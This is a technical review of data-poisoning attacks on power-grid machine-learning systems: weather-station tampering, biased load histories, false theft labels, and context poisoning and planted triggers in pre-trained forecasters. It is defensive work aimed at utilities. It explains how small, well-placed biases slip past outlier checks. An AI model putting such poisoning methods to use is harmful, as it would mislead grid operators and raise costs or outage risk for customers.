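The best-documented recent case involves a weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport in France. According to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026), the temperature there jumped unexpectedly by 4°C on the evening of April 6, 2026 and by 5°C on the evening of April 15. Customers of Polymarket, a website for betting on real-world events, had staked about $1.4 million on the highest temperatures of those two days, and one of them made more than $21,000.

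The second jump was especially odd because the temperature was already falling. It had reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon and dropped to 16.9°C, then rose to 21.9°C in 12 minutes while the humidity fell sharply. Météo-France, the national weather service, inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police. Michigan Public (2026) reported that users of online forums had suggested someone held a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer to the sensor, but nobody has publicly established the method or the culprit. The investigation was still open at the end of August.

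Gamblers have tried to falsify weather data before. Aeon's *What is the real cost of betting on weather catastrophes* describes a 1950 police raid on an illegal weather lottery in St. Louis that reportedly took in $2.6 million a year. Gamblers of that era tried to bribe US weather officials to falsify temperatures, and tampered with government reports before they reached the newspapers.

None of these gamblers was trying to poison a grid model, and two false evenings would hardly affect a forecasting model trained on several years of hourly data. The effect is larger for a model that uses daily maximum temperatures, because the Paris record would give it 21.9°C for April 15 instead of 18.8°C. The case matters more to utilities as evidence that someone may be able to alter an official reading without breaking into a computer. The incentive to do so is also growing. Kalshi, another betting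 platform, told Claims Journal that trading in its weather and climate contracts had risen 500% so far in 2026 and was on pace to reach $1.1 billion a year.

Polymarket responded by switching its Paris contracts to Le Bourget airport. A utility can similarly train its models on data from several stations, so that no single sensor determines the temperature used for a whole region.

### Checking a delivery

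The utility compares the vendor's temperatures with an independent source by subtracting the independent series from the vendor's and averaging the difference by month. A steady difference is normal. For example, a station 100 meters higher than its reference point should be about 0.65°C cooler. A change in the difference is more suspicious. If the vendor's values were 0.4°C warmer than the reference for three years and have been 1.4°C warmer since March, the vendor may have replaced a sensor or switched to another station, or someone may have altered the data. The utility should find out which before training on the data.

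Two vendors may have used the same airport thermometer, in which case their agreement proves very little. A reanalysis is a better check, although the weather center may have used that thermometer too, among many other observations. If the utility has its own thermometers at substations, they are probably the best reference.

Harmless differences in format can look like errors. Interactive Brokers explains that automated US stations convert whole degrees Fahrenheit to whole degrees Celsius before sending some of their reports, and users then convert them back, so a reading of 51°F becomes 11°C and then 52°F. Mismatched time stamps cause larger errors. *CrowdQC+* (2021), a paper on a program for checking citizen weather stations, reports that one company labeled each hourly average with the start of the hour, so the labels had to be moved by an hour to match the other data. A utility that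 misses such a shift will pair each load with the wrong hour's temperature.

It helps to compare a station's readings with those of its neighbors, because simple tests on a single station would probably have missed the Paris jump. Before using professional stations as a reference, *CrowdQC+* removed readings outside −40 to 60°C and jumps of more than 6°C in five minutes, 10°C in 15 minutes or 20°C in an hour. The Paris rise of 5°C in 12 minutes is within all these limits. Each series was also inspected by eye, which might have caught it.

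A comparison with neighbors has a much better chance. The Norwegian weather service runs a sequence of such tests in a program called Titan, which Båserud, Lussana and colleagues (2020), in *TITAN automatic spatial quality control of meteorological in-situ observations*, describe. It first removes missing values and those that are impossible for the sensor or extreme for the season. Next comes the "buddy check", which adjusts the surrounding readings for elevation and calculates

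$$z = \frac{T - \bar T}{s},$$

where $T$ is the station's temperature, $\bar T$ is the average of its neighbors and $s$ is their standard deviation. If the neighbors average 17.0°C with a standard deviation of 0.8°C, a reading of 21.9°C gives a $z$ of about 6. Climatologists often treat anything above 5 as an outlier.

A more refined test predicts the station's temperature from its neighbors without using its own reading, then divides the squared difference between reading and prediction by the uncertainty of both. This makes the test stricter where stations are dense, so a remote station gets the least protection. The program records which test a reading failed, and a utility should keep that information with its training data. The utility should not assume that public data has passed these tests. In 2020, for example, the Norwegian service did not use Titan to validate the observations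 in its public archive.

Citizen stations need stricter checks because many of them stand in the sun or close to a wall and read too high. Titan therefore lets users set tighter limits for warm errors than for cold ones. It can also exclude citizen stations when it judges official ones in the first round of the buddy check. *CrowdQC+* needs no official stations because it compares each citizen station with the rest. In tests on hundreds of stations in Amsterdam and Toulouse, the data it kept was closer to professional measurements than the data its predecessor kept.

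All these methods assume that most of the neighbors are right. That is reasonable for broken sensors, which usually fail one at a time. It is less safe against someone who controls many stations, or who alters a vendor's file after the vendor's checks and shifts a whole region's values by the same amount. The comparison with an independent source is better suited to finding such a shift.

Before anyone corrects or removes a value, the utility stores the vendor's data as delivered, in read-only form, with its hash, the date and the vendor's description of its method. Corrections go into a separate copy. Otherwise the utility cannot tell later whether a strange value came from the vendor or from its own staff.

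The utility should compare each new delivery with the last. Deliveries must overlap for this to work, so the utility should ask for some or all of the old months again. If 1,000 of the about 26,300 hourly temperatures in a three-year history have changed, staff should check when the changes occur and whether the values rose or fell. Small changes in both directions across the last three months are probably the normal replacement of preliminary values. If all 1,000 are on summer afternoons and lower than before, the vendor needs to explain why. The comparison also shows whether the vendor has corrected a known fault. A history downloaded before such a correction can keep the false value indefinitely.

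A utility can check its vendor's weather data by testing whether the relation between temperature and its own customers' load, which the vendor can't see, has changed. Sobhani's method estimates temperature with a regression on the load in the current hour and the three hours on either side, along with the month, hour and weekday. The same load can occur on a cold day or a hot one, so the method has separate equations for cold and hot weather and chooses between them using the usual temperature for that month and hour. It then flags every hour in which the recorded temperature differs from the estimate by more than $\mu + \sigma$, where $\mu$ is the average difference and $\sigma$ measures its spread.

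Sobhani tested the method by changing randomly chosen temperatures by a fixed percentage. At 60°F, a 5% change is 3°F and a 40% change is 24°F. The table shows four of the 32 combinations. The share of the history that was removed is calculated from the other columns.

| Hours altered | Size of change | Altered hours missed | Good hours flagged | History removed | Load forecast error, before and after removal |
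|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 80% | 6% | 7% | 6.07%, 6.06% |
| 10% | 40% | 4% | 2% | 11% | 7.49%, 6.12% |
| 40% | 5% | 83% | 4% | 9% | 6.69%, 6.49% |
| 40% | 40% | 28% | under 1% | 29% | 10.63%, 8.24% |

The method detects large errors well but misses most small ones of about 3°F, which are similar in size to the changes in the Swiss experiment. In the first row, nearly three-quarters of the hours it removes contain good data.

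The method also had mixed results on unaltered data from New England. Sobhani paired eight load zones with seven weather stations, and the method flagged between 3.4% and 8.45% of the temperatures. Removing them improved the load forecast in 32 of the 56 pairs. Connecticut's forecast error fell from 6.19% to 5.98% with Boston's temperatures, while New Hampshire's rose from 3.36% to 3.44% with temperatures from Worcester, Massachusetts. Many of the flagged values may have been correct, since the method flagged up to 6% of good hours in the earlier test. But some were clearly wrong, such as temperatures that stayed exactly the same for several hours. The New England data is a public benchmark, so researchers who don't clean it train their models on those wrong values.

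A utility should therefore use the method to choose which hours to examine, not to delete everything it flags. The utility also needs a different version to find a lasting shift, because Sobhani fitted the regression to the same history it was meant to check. If every temperature in that history is 2°F too high, the estimates will be too high as well. The utility can instead fit the regression to older years that it has already frozen and checked, then apply it to the new delivery. Averaging the signed differences by month makes a small, steady shift easier to see than testing one hour at a time.

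The relation can also change because customers use electricity differently. Heat pumps raise winter demand, and rooftop solar lowers the demand that the utility sees on sunny days. To distinguish this from a fault in the temperatures, the utility can repeat the test with the independent series from the first check. If the change appears only with the vendor's temperatures, the vendor's data are probably wrong. If it appears with both series, the cause is more likely to be a change in customers' behavior or an error in the load data.

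## Testing how far a corrupted history can shift a load forecast

Checks on meter, sensor and weather data will miss some false records, so a utility also needs to know how much harm those could do. Suppose the true load is 1,000 MW at 20°C and rises by 20 MW per degree. The training history has 50 hours at 20°C and 50 at 30°C, when the load is 1,200 MW. The utility fits a straight line by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared errors, and the line correctly forecasts 1,300 MW at 35°C.

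An attacker now lowers ten of the 30°C records by 10%, or 120 MW each. The average at 30°C drops to 1,176 MW and the fitted slope falls from 20 to 17.6 MW per degree, so the forecast for 35°C falls to 1,264 MW. If the attacker lowers five records at each temperature instead, the forecast falls only to 1,287 MW. If all ten lowered records are at 20°C, the line becomes steeper and the forecast rises to 1,310 MW, even though the attacker only lowered loads.

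The poisoning rate is 10% in all three cases. The results differ because a least-squares forecast is a weighted sum of the recorded loads, and the weights depend on temperature. With $n$ records at temperatures $x_i$, whose average is $\bar x$, the weight of record $i$ in the forecast for temperature $x^*$ is

$$w_i = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x^*-\bar x)(x_i-\bar x)}{\sum_j (x_j-\bar x)^2}.$$

For a forecast at 35°C, each 30°C record has a weight of 0.03 and each 20°C record has a weight of −0.01. Lowering one 30°C record by 120 MW therefore lowers the forecast by 3.6 MW, and ten such changes lower it by 36 MW. Lowering all 50 of the 30°C records by only 24 MW each, or 2%, also lowers the forecast by 36 MW.

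A similar formula works for any ordinary linear regression, so a utility can list the records that most influence a summer peak forecast without refitting the model. For neural networks and other nonlinear models, the utility has to alter the data and retrain.

### Experiments on load histories

In the standard experiment, researchers corrupt randomly chosen hours of the load history. Luo, Hong and Fang (2018), in *Benchmarking robustness of load forecasting models under data integrity attacks*, multiplied loads in a public history from the Global Energy Forecasting Competition 2012 by random factors, trained four kinds of model on the result and forecast a year ahead. Support vector regression, which ignores small errors and penalizes larger ones in proportion to their size, was the most robust, followed closely by multiple linear regression. Neural networks and a method called fuzzy interaction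 regression were less robust. Luo, Hong and Fang concluded that none of the four gave satisfactory forecasts under large attacks.

In a later paper, *A robust support vector regression model for electric load forecasting* (2022), Luo, Hong and colleagues used the same data and included much smaller attacks. They trained models on hourly loads and temperatures from 2005 and 2006, then tested them on untouched data from 2007. The linear model was the standard benchmark described in the previous section. The table shows mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) for the total load of 20 zones. The increases are averages because the size of the change varied randomly from hour to hour.

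| Hours altered | Change to those hours | Linear regression | Support vector regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 5.22% | 6.31% |
| 5% | Up 50% | 5.31% | 6.26% |
| 5% | Up 200% | 9.96% | 6.24% |
| 40% | Down 10% | 6.97% | 8.50% |
| 40% | Down 50% | 20.93% | 14.70% |
| 40% | Up 50% | 17.41% | 6.91% |
| 100% | Up 2.5% | 5.09% | 5.92% |
| 100% | Up 15% | 12.80% | 12.07% |

For large random changes, the linear model's error is roughly the share of hours altered times the average change. For example, tripling the load in 5% of hours adds 10% to the average load in the history and produces an error of about 10%. That attack has almost no effect on support vector regression, because a few extreme values have little influence on it. Support vector regression offers much less protection when the recorded load is somewhat too high in every hour. The robust regression methods in the same paper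 also failed in that case, with errors above 11%.

Raising every hour's load by an average of 2.5% made the linear forecast slightly more accurate. The most likely explanation is that the clean model forecast a little too low for 2007, so the upward bias canceled part of its error. The 40% rows are consistent with this, since lowering loads by half reduced accuracy more than raising them by half. A utility that compares only MAPE before and after a change in its load history could therefore mistake a successful attack for an improvement. It should also measure how far and in which direction its forecasts have moved.

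Luo and colleagues got similar results when they repeated one of their larger attacks on data from New England. The attack lowered loads by an average of 30% in 70% of hours. The linear model's error was 19% for the region as a whole, compared with 22% in the competition data.

Most of these attacks would be obvious on a graph, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a small part of what an attacker could do. They did not try a slowly growing bias, false weather or calendar data, or an attack concentrated on peak periods. The worked example suggests that targeting peak periods could matter a great deal, because hot hours have three times the weight of an average hour in its 35°C forecast. Tests with random changes probably understate the harm that the same number of well-placed changes could do.

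In *Poisoning Attack on Load Forecasting*, Liang, He and Chen (2019) derived a formula that estimates how a round of changes to the training data would alter a linear model, without refitting it. They used the formula to search for harmful combinations of changes, then reused the results against other models, including neural networks. According to Agah and colleagues, Liang's team corrupted the load and temperature histories, separately and together. The attacks succeeded on the competition data even though an outlier detector screened the records.

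An outlier detector usually checks whether each record is far from normal, but the forecast depends on all of them together. In the worked example, 50 loads are each 2% too low, and each looks ordinary on its own. The error in their average can be seen only by comparing it with another source for the same hours.

Wind forecasts have a similar weakness. *Robustness of short term wind power forecasting* compared six models in repeated simulations of false-data attacks and found that none stayed accurate when the attacks were very strong.

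### Two results that need care

*Bi-level Poisoning Attack Model and Countermeasure for Appliance Consumption Data* (Billah, Anwar and colleagues, 2021) reports that a 10% poisoning rate can change predicted energy use by up to 287%, the most dramatic figure in this literature. The study used data from a single low-energy house, with readings taken every ten minutes, along with room temperatures, humidity and weather from a nearby airport. The simulated attacker falsifies sensor readings on their way to the server and also inserts records designed to do as much damage as possible during training.

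That percentage refers to one prediction, for a moment when the appliances used 580 watt-hours. The paper lists changes for three linear models at poisoning rates from 1% to 10%. For all three models, the change at each of the six rates above 4% is, to within 0.02 percentage points, a sum of changes at lower rates. For the model with the 287% result, the change was 51.62% at a rate of 2% and 118.17% at 4%. Twice the second figure plus the first is 287.96%, exactly the change listed for 10%. Separate experiments would not produce this pattern, so the 287% looks like an extrapolation, though the paper does not describe it as one. A utility should not use it to estimate the exposure of its own forecaster. Even a sound result for one house would be weak evidence about a regional load, which is far steadier.

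Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *Research on Data Poisoning Attack against Smart Grid Cyber–Physical System*, forecast the output of a power plant instead of demand. Their 9,568 hourly records combine the plant's net output with air temperature, pressure, humidity and exhaust vacuum. A linear model learned from the records in batches as they arrived, and the attacker altered the inputs of 5, 10, 15 or 20% of the records. The attacker knew the model's type but not its parameters, and could see and change the current batch.

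At a poisoning rate of 20%, the mean squared error rose from about 0.0037 to about 0.04. The researchers had rescaled output to run from 0 to 1, so the square root of each figure gives the typical error as a share of the plant's output range. That error grew from about 6% to about 20%. Some of the false predictions deviated by more than the 5% that Zhu and colleagues consider safe.

These results depend heavily on how the model was trained. Each new batch completely replaced the old one, so the model had no long history to dilute the false records. The attacks did the most harm per second of computing with batches of about 285 records, of which the attacker altered 57. With hourly data, 285 records cover 12 days. A model trained on several years of data would be much harder to shift by altering 57 records.

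### From a wrong forecast to higher costs

Operators decide a day ahead which plants to start, because many need hours to reach full power. Suppose the operator in the worked example schedules enough plants to cover the forecast plus 40 MW of reserve. Using the false forecast of 1,264 MW, the operator schedules 1,304 MW, but demand reaches 1,300 MW. Only 4 MW of reserve remains, so if a generator fails or the day is slightly hotter than expected, the operator has to buy power at short notice or cut off customers.

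When a load forecast is too high, the cost rises unevenly with the error. An extra 10 MW may cost very little if the plants already running can supply it, but it can also be just enough to make the operator start another plant and keep it at its minimum output for hours.

Some attackers might gain from these errors. Alfeld, Zhu and Barford (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models*, point out that a trader may want to push other people's predictions in a profitable direction. An electricity trader who knew that a large buyer would underestimate demand on hot days could expect the buyer to need more power at the last minute.

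An attacker who wants to raise costs would look for the hours when forecast errors are most expensive. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2023) designed such an attack in *Vulnerability and Impact of Machine Learning-Based Inertia Forecasting*. Inertia is the energy stored in the spinning parts of generators, and it slows the fall in a grid's frequency when a power plant fails. Wind and solar plants usually contribute little inertia, so operators need to forecast how much the other plants will supply and may have to schedule more of those plants.

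*Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid (2023)*, a review, explains the attack, which maximizes operating cost while keeping the forecast error small. It changes some of the training inputs but not the recorded answers. The search alternates between adjusting the false data and refitting the model, so it follows the two-level problem set out in the background section.

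The study's poisoning test shows that low forecast error can coexist with high cost. Because the test used a linear model and altered a large share of the training records, it is weak evidence that an attacker could do this to a modern nonlinear forecaster with a few changes. A separate simulation study, *Evaluation of the impact of inertia on system operation cost*, supports the point about error and cost. It found that overestimating and underestimating inertia raise costs by different amounts, so an average that treats both errors alike can hide the expensive ones.

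If a poisoned load forecast is 2.8% too low in the 20 most critical hours of a year and correct in the rest, MAPE rises by less than 0.01 percentage points, which nobody would notice in an annual accuracy report.

Poisoning could also cause damage without changing the load forecast. Some researchers are training neural networks to replace the calculations that decide how much each plant should produce. *Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality* (Agah, Li and Mohammadi, 2025) compares three designs for such a network under poisoning. A utility that uses such a network has to protect the network's training data as well as the load history.

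### Who could alter that much data

Changing 40% of two years of hourly loads means editing about 7,000 records. Someone with permission to edit the database could do this with one short script, but it is very difficult for anyone else, so the attacker's access is a better guide to feasibility than the poisoning rates in these experiments. Chen and colleagues chose to study run-time manipulation of weather data partly because operators often keep the trained model safe but have to take weather forecasts from outside sources.

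An attacker without access to the archive might still falsify live readings that later enter it. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Industrial IoT*, a systematic review, calls for more research on this route. An insider can edit old records in an afternoon, but falsifying live readings is slower because each hour of false data must first pass through the control room. The attacker also risks discovery every day the attack continues.

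Falsifying individual meters is even less promising for a system-wide forecast. If 500,000 homes each use 2 kW, their total is 1,000 MW. To lower that by 10%, an attacker would have to make 50,000 meters report zero, or all 500,000 report 10% too little. Once a script has added up the readings, the attacker can get the same result by editing one number per hour. A utility should therefore protect the table of totals at least as well as the meter readings. For a forecast of one feeder with 100 homes, though, ten false meters could be enough.

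There is often an independent record of total load. The New England data that Luo and colleagues used comes from meters accurate enough to settle wholesale market payments. An intruder who edits a utility's training table does not change the market operator's copy, so comparing the two would expose the edit. However, the utility has to compare them before retraining, and both must cover the same area and define load the same way.

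Human review would stop the crudest attacks. Anyone who plots load against temperature would see that 40% of the points are half as high as they should be, and several teams in the forecasting competitions removed outliers before fitting their models. Small biases are harder to detect. In the worked example, the poisoned forecast is correct at 20°C and 2% too low at 30°C. The benchmark model's ordinary error is about 5%, so nobody would notice a 2% bias on a single day. If daily errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 5%, the average error is two standard errors from zero after about 25 days at 30°C. Errors on consecutive hot days tend to be similar, so detection could take longer.

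Forecasters are also used to bad data. Tao Hong, who worked on several of these studies, calls data quality a "big challenge" in load forecasting practice in the introduction to Yue, Hong and Wang (2019), *Descriptive analytics based anomaly detection for cybersecure load forecasting*. Staff who see strange values every month may reasonably assume that the next ones have an innocent cause.

Frequent refitting on recent data can make a model easier to poison, but it can also remove false data sooner. Ten false days make up 0.9% of a three-year training window but 17% of a 60-day window, so an attacker needs far fewer changes to shift a model trained on the shorter one. However, the false days drop out of the 60-day window after two months, while they stay in the longer one for three years. A utility can limit both problems by training one model on each window and investigating when their forecasts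 begin to diverge.

### Pre-trained forecasting models

The experiments on load histories mostly used models that a utility trains from scratch on its own data. Newer forecasters often start from a time-series foundation model, which a developer has trained on a large collection of series from many fields. The utility supplies a stretch of recent load, called the context, and the model predicts the load that follows. The utility may not have to adjust any of the model's parameters.

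This makes the model itself harder to corrupt through the utility's archive, but false values in the context can affect the next forecast. *GITCO (2026)* warns that "context poisoning" can cause "catastrophic forecasting errors" in these models, and mentions energy forecasting among the uses at risk. It proposes a filter that determines when to change the context before it reaches the model.

Foundation models for tables work in a similar way. The user gives the model a table of past cases with their answers, such as the load for a given date and weather, and the model uses them to predict the answer for a new case. *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models (2026)*, from November, studies attacks on that table. These are run-time attacks if the model's parameters never change, but this makes little difference to the utility, because the false records are in the same stored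 history and can cause errors for as long as staff use it.

Fine-tuning a pre-trained model on local data brings back the risk of ordinary poisoning, and possibly of the planted triggers that *TimeGuard (2026)* tries to defend against. A search found no published measurement of how far a realistically falsified utility history would shift a pre-trained model's load forecasts, but a utility can measure this on its own model.

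### An exposure test

The test shows how small a change to the history would cause an operating problem. Staff run it on an isolated copy of the data and never write the altered values back to the archive. They reserve at least one recent year of checked measurements for testing and leave it unaltered in every run.

The corrupted copy should pass through the same cleaning steps as real training data. Otherwise the test will exaggerate the damage by including values that the utility would normally remove. Staff then train the model several times on the clean history, because neural networks give slightly different results each time they are trained. If the clean models differ by 8 MW on a hot afternoon, a 5 MW shift after poisoning can't be attributed to the poisoning.

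| Records to alter | Changes to try | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Hottest or coldest 1, 5 and 10% of hours | Loads 2, 5 and 10% too high or too low | Exposure at peak demand |
| The same number of hours, chosen at random | The same changes | How much placement matters |
| Last 30 and 60 days | The same changes | The influence of recent data |
| Runs of consecutive hours | An error that grows to 10% and then shrinks | Whether cleaning handles gradual changes |
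| Temperatures in the hottest or coldest hours | 1, 2 and 4°F too high or too low | Exposure to a false weather history |

The random case makes the results comparable with published ones. The gradual pattern comes from Jiao, Tang and colleagues (2019), who used it and random changes to test linear load models in *Ensuring Cyberattack-Resilient Load Forecasting with A Robust Statistical Method*. They caution that they tried only these two patterns, and only on a type of model suited to long-term forecasting. A utility should add any pattern that its own systems make easy, such as a wrong scaling factor on one substation for a whole summer.

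For each row, staff should also identify a person or account that could make the change. *Cybersecurity and Privacy in AI* (2023), from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, covers the participants, data and threats in machine-learning demand forecasting and can serve as a starting point. If only two administrators can edit old loads but 40 people can edit the table of recent ones, the 60-day case deserves more attention.

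After each run, staff subtract the clean model's forecast from the poisoned model's for every hour of the test year, then average the signed differences by temperature, season and time of day. They also record MAPE, the largest error at peak demand and the number of hours in which the forecast error exceeds the reserve. To find the difference in cost, they run both forecasts through the utility's scheduling software. A utility without suitable software could adapt the open-source package from Chen and colleagues, which simulates market operations.

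The choice of weather data affects these results. Li (2022), in *Short Term Ex-ante Load Forecasting*, points out that most published work tests models on the actual weather, while power companies must rely on weather forecasts. Staff should run the test with the forecasts available at the time, if the utility has kept them. Errors from a poisoned model may use up some of the reserve meant to cover ordinary errors in the weather forecast, and a test with the actual temperatures would miss this.

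Finally, staff find the smallest change that causes an unacceptable result and check whether their existing controls would have caught it. Suppose the operator in the worked example can tolerate a forecast that is 20 MW too low at 35°C. Each hot record has a weight of 0.03, so the total reduction across the 50 hot records must stay below about 667 MW, an average of 13 MW (1.1%) per record. If the utility's comparison with an independent source can detect only shifts of 3% or more in hot-weather load, it is not sensitive enough to protect this forecast.

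## Testing theft detectors and event classifiers trained on false labels

A theft detector is trained on labels from inspectors, who visit customers, look for tampering and record "theft" or "honest". Load forecasters get their labels from meters instead, so a utility can check them against other meters. The theft detector helps to choose the next inspections, and their results go into the next round of training, as *Large-Scale Detection of Non-Technical Losses in Imbalanced Data Sets* (2016) describes.

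### How uncaught thieves become "honest" customers

Inspectors reach only some customers, and developers often label the rest honest. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Electricity-Theft Behavior via Multi-Source Data*, had nearly two years of daily readings from 310,786 customers in China's Zhejiang province. Staff of State Grid, the state-owned utility, had confirmed 4,501 of them (1.45%) as thieves. The researchers treated the other 306,285 as honest, assuming that uncaught thieves were very rare.

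Suppose 3,000 of a utility's 100,000 customers steal electricity and inspectors have caught 1,000 of them. The training table lists 99,000 customers as honest, including the 2,000 uncaught thieves. About 2% of the "honest" labels are false, but two-thirds of the thieves are labeled honest. If the caught thieves are typical, each pattern of theft appears twice as often under "honest" as under "theft". Training on these labels makes the detector less likely to flag the uncaught thieves, who then escape inspection and keep their false labels.

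Electricity thieves can poison a detector's training data without breaking into the utility's computers. They falsify their readings to lower their bills and may not know that a detector exists, but the effect on the model is the same as if an intruder had edited the inspection records.

Inspections can produce false labels too. Glauner, Meira and colleagues (2016), in *The Challenge of Non-Technical Loss Detection Using Artificial Intelligence*, noticed wrong labels in Brazilian inspection records. They suggest that some customers bribed or threatened the technician, or hid the theft too well. Mistakes in data processing can also cause an honest customer to be labelled a thief. Even correct labels may be vague. In the Chinese records used in *Non-technical Loss Detection with Statistical Profile Images Based on Semi-supervised Learning* (2019), a label shows only whether an anomaly ever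 occurred in a customer's history, so a detector may learn to treat a thief's honest months as theft.

### Meter tampering in Puerto Rico

In 2009 an electric utility in Puerto Rico asked the FBI to investigate widespread theft that it linked to its new smart meters. KrebsOnSecurity (2012) obtained the alert the FBI sent to the industry in May 2010. The FBI believed employees of the utility and former employees of the meter's manufacturer were reprogramming meters for cash, charging $300 to $1,000 for a home and about $3,000 for a business. This typically cut a customer's bill by 50 to 75%. About 10% of meters in a spot check had false settings or other alterations, and the FBI estimated the losses could reach $400 million a year.

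The article does not mention a theft detector, and the people involved wanted money. But the altered meters looked intact and kept reporting, so a utility that trained a detector on their readings would have labeled most of those customers honest. If the spot check was representative, roughly one "honest" label in ten would have been false. The article doesn't explain how the utility chose which meters to check, so the true rate could have been lower. The role of insiders is also worrying, because an employee who sells altered meters might be able to influence the inspection records.

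Estimates of the total cost of theft are rough. Hu and colleagues cite a worldwide figure of $96 billion a year, which includes other "non-technical" losses, such as those from faulty meters and billing errors. In 2026 Banerjee and colleagues put theft in the United States at up to $6 billion a year. A decade earlier, Glauner and colleagues gave a range for all non-technical losses in the United Kingdom and the United States, and its upper end was also $6 billion. Later papers seem to repeat the figure from earlier ones, and a utility can't use it to work out how many of its own labels are false.

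### An experiment with Irish households

Takiddin, Ismail and colleagues measured how much false labels weaken a theft detector in *Robust Electricity Theft Detection Against Data Poisoning Attacks in Smart Grids* (2021). They used readings from 3,000 households in an Irish smart-meter trial, recorded every 30 minutes for about 18 months. They assumed that every household was honest, so they had to simulate the thefts. *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Electricity Theft Detection with Dynamic Billing and Load Monitoring* (2020), which used 200 meters from the same trial, made the same assumption.

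Six formulas altered each household's readings. Two reduce every reading, by a fixed or a varying fraction. One replaces the readings with zero for part of the day. Two replace every reading with the day's average, either unchanged or multiplied by a varying fraction. The sixth reverses the order of the day's readings, which leaves the total unchanged but can move heavy use to cheaper hours.

The researchers then labeled some of the thefts as honest, poisoning the data of 10, 20 or 30% of customers. They trained seven common detectors, both as one model for all customers and as a separate model for each. For the separate models, the poisoning rate is the share of that customer's records that were poisoned. The table shows the weakest of the seven, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), the strongest, an autoencoder (a network that compresses a day's readings and rebuilds them),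 and two combined detectors. The detection rate is the share of thefts flagged, and the false alarm rate is the share of honest records flagged.

| Detector | Detection rate, correct labels | 10% poisoned | 20% poisoned | 30% poisoned | False alarm rate, correct labels and 30% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, one per customer | 79.1% | 74.3% | 68.7% | 62.0% | 19.4%, 35.1% |
| Random forest, one for all | 82.2% | 77.8% | 72.7% | 66.8% | 17.6%, 33.3% |
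| Autoencoder, one per customer | 92.0% | 87.7% | 82.7% | 76.7% | 8.3%, 22.5% |
| Autoencoder, one for all | 94.1% | 90.2% | 85.8% | 80.8% | 5.2%, 18.4% |
| Averaging ensemble | 94.6% | 91.3% | 87.1% | 81.3% | 4.8%, 17.8% |
| Sequential ensemble | 95.2% | 94.3% | 93.3% | 92.2% | 2.9%, 5.8% |

Detection fell most, by 17 percentage points, for the random forests with one model per customer. With 30% poisoning, detection averaged over the seven detectors was about four points higher for shared models than for separate ones. Takiddin and colleagues conclude that sharing makes a detector more robust, but it reduced the damage from poisoning by only about 1.4 points, since the shared models were already 2.6 points ahead with correct labels.

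The sequential ensemble held up far better, losing three points. It passes the readings through three networks in turn. First, an autoencoder with an attention layer reconstructs the day's readings, giving more weight to the most informative half-hours. Reconstruction tends to keep common patterns and lose unusual ones, so a minority of mislabeled days may have less influence on what the next network receives. Gated recurrent units then process the reconstructed day in order, and their gates control how much of the earlier readings they retain. This lets them learn patterns that unfold over several hours, such as a missing evening peak. Finally, a fully connected layer combines the results into a decision.

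This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. All three parts learn together from the same false labels, and the paper reports no test with one part removed. The averaging ensemble runs the same three kinds of network side by side and lost 13 points, so running them in sequence seems to matter.

False alarms rose for every detector, which is puzzling because labeling thefts as honest should make a detector less likely to flag theft, and that would normally reduce false alarms. Takiddin and colleagues don't explain the increase.

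The way they balanced the data may also make some detectors look more accurate than they are. Six false versions of each household's history gave them far more examples of theft than of honest consumption, so they generated artificial honest days until the two classes were about equal. For detectors that learn from both classes, they did this before dividing the data into training and test sets, so some test days may closely resemble training days.

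In practice, far fewer than half of all records involve theft, so false alarms matter more. Suppose 1.45% of 100,000 customers steal, as in the Zhejiang records, and the sequential ensemble's rates apply to customers. With correct labels, the ensemble flags 1,380 thieves and 2,858 honest customers, so the utility finds one thief for every 3.1 inspections. With 30% poisoning, it flags 1,337 thieves and 5,716 honest customers, or one thief for every 5.3 inspections. Poisoning lowers the detection rate by only three points but raises the number of inspections needed to find each thief by about 70%.

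Which labels are false probably also matters. Takiddin and colleagues flipped labels at random, which leaves plenty of correctly labeled examples of each kind of theft. In practice, false labels are concentrated among the thefts that inspectors and existing detectors miss. For instance, if inspectors never recognize reprogrammed meters, every such case in the training set is labeled "honest", and the detector has no correct example to learn from.

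### Evidence from real inspection records

A search found no study that repeated this experiment on real inspection records. Studies of those records show that theft is much harder to detect in them, even without deliberately falsified labels. Hu and colleagues trained their detector on the first 80% of the records by date and tested it on the rest. It found 34% of the confirmed thieves, and 23% of the customers it flagged were confirmed thieves. Glauner and colleagues describe three methods tested on the records of about 700,000 Brazilian customers. The best scored 0.55 on a scale where random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

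False labels can also distort these scores. When a detector correctly flags a thief whom nobody has caught, the test counts a false alarm. In a field trial in August 2019, Hu and colleagues' detector flagged 20 customers in Hangzhou for State Grid. Inspectors caught three and strongly suspected another six, but found no clear evidence against those six, perhaps because they had restored their meters before the visit. The detector's precision was therefore between 15 and 45%, depending on how many of the six were stealing. If the utility records all 17 unproven cases as honest, up to six of the new labels will be false.

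Another set of State Grid records, covering 42,372 consumers, has 10.7 normal customers for each thief, according to *CTGAN–ENN Resampling for Imbalanced Electricity Theft Detection*. Thieves make up about 8.5% of this dataset, nearly six times their share in Zhejiang. A false alarm rate that looks acceptable here could overwhelm inspectors where theft is rarer.

A utility can run the missing experiment on its own records. Staff make copies of the training table, relabel 10, 20 or 30% of the confirmed thefts in each as honest, train a model on each copy, and test the models on confirmed cases kept out of training. They should do this once with thefts chosen at random and once with all the thefts of one type or from one district, which is closer to what a blind spot or a dishonest inspector would produce. The original labels already contain an unknown number of errors, so the test measures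 only the damage from the added errors.

### Event classifiers on power lines

An event classifier identifies the cause or origin of a disturbance. *Poisoning Attack against Event Classification in Distribution Synchrophasor Measurements* (Kamal, Shahsavari and Mohsenian-Rad, 2021) studies a classifier that decides whether an event began on the feeder or elsewhere in the grid. It uses data from two micro-PMUs, which are GPS-synchronized sensors that measure voltage and current on distribution lines about 120 times a second. The classifier learns from past events that engineers labeled using utility logs and their knowledge of the network. If it is wrong, a crew may look for a failing device in the wrong place.

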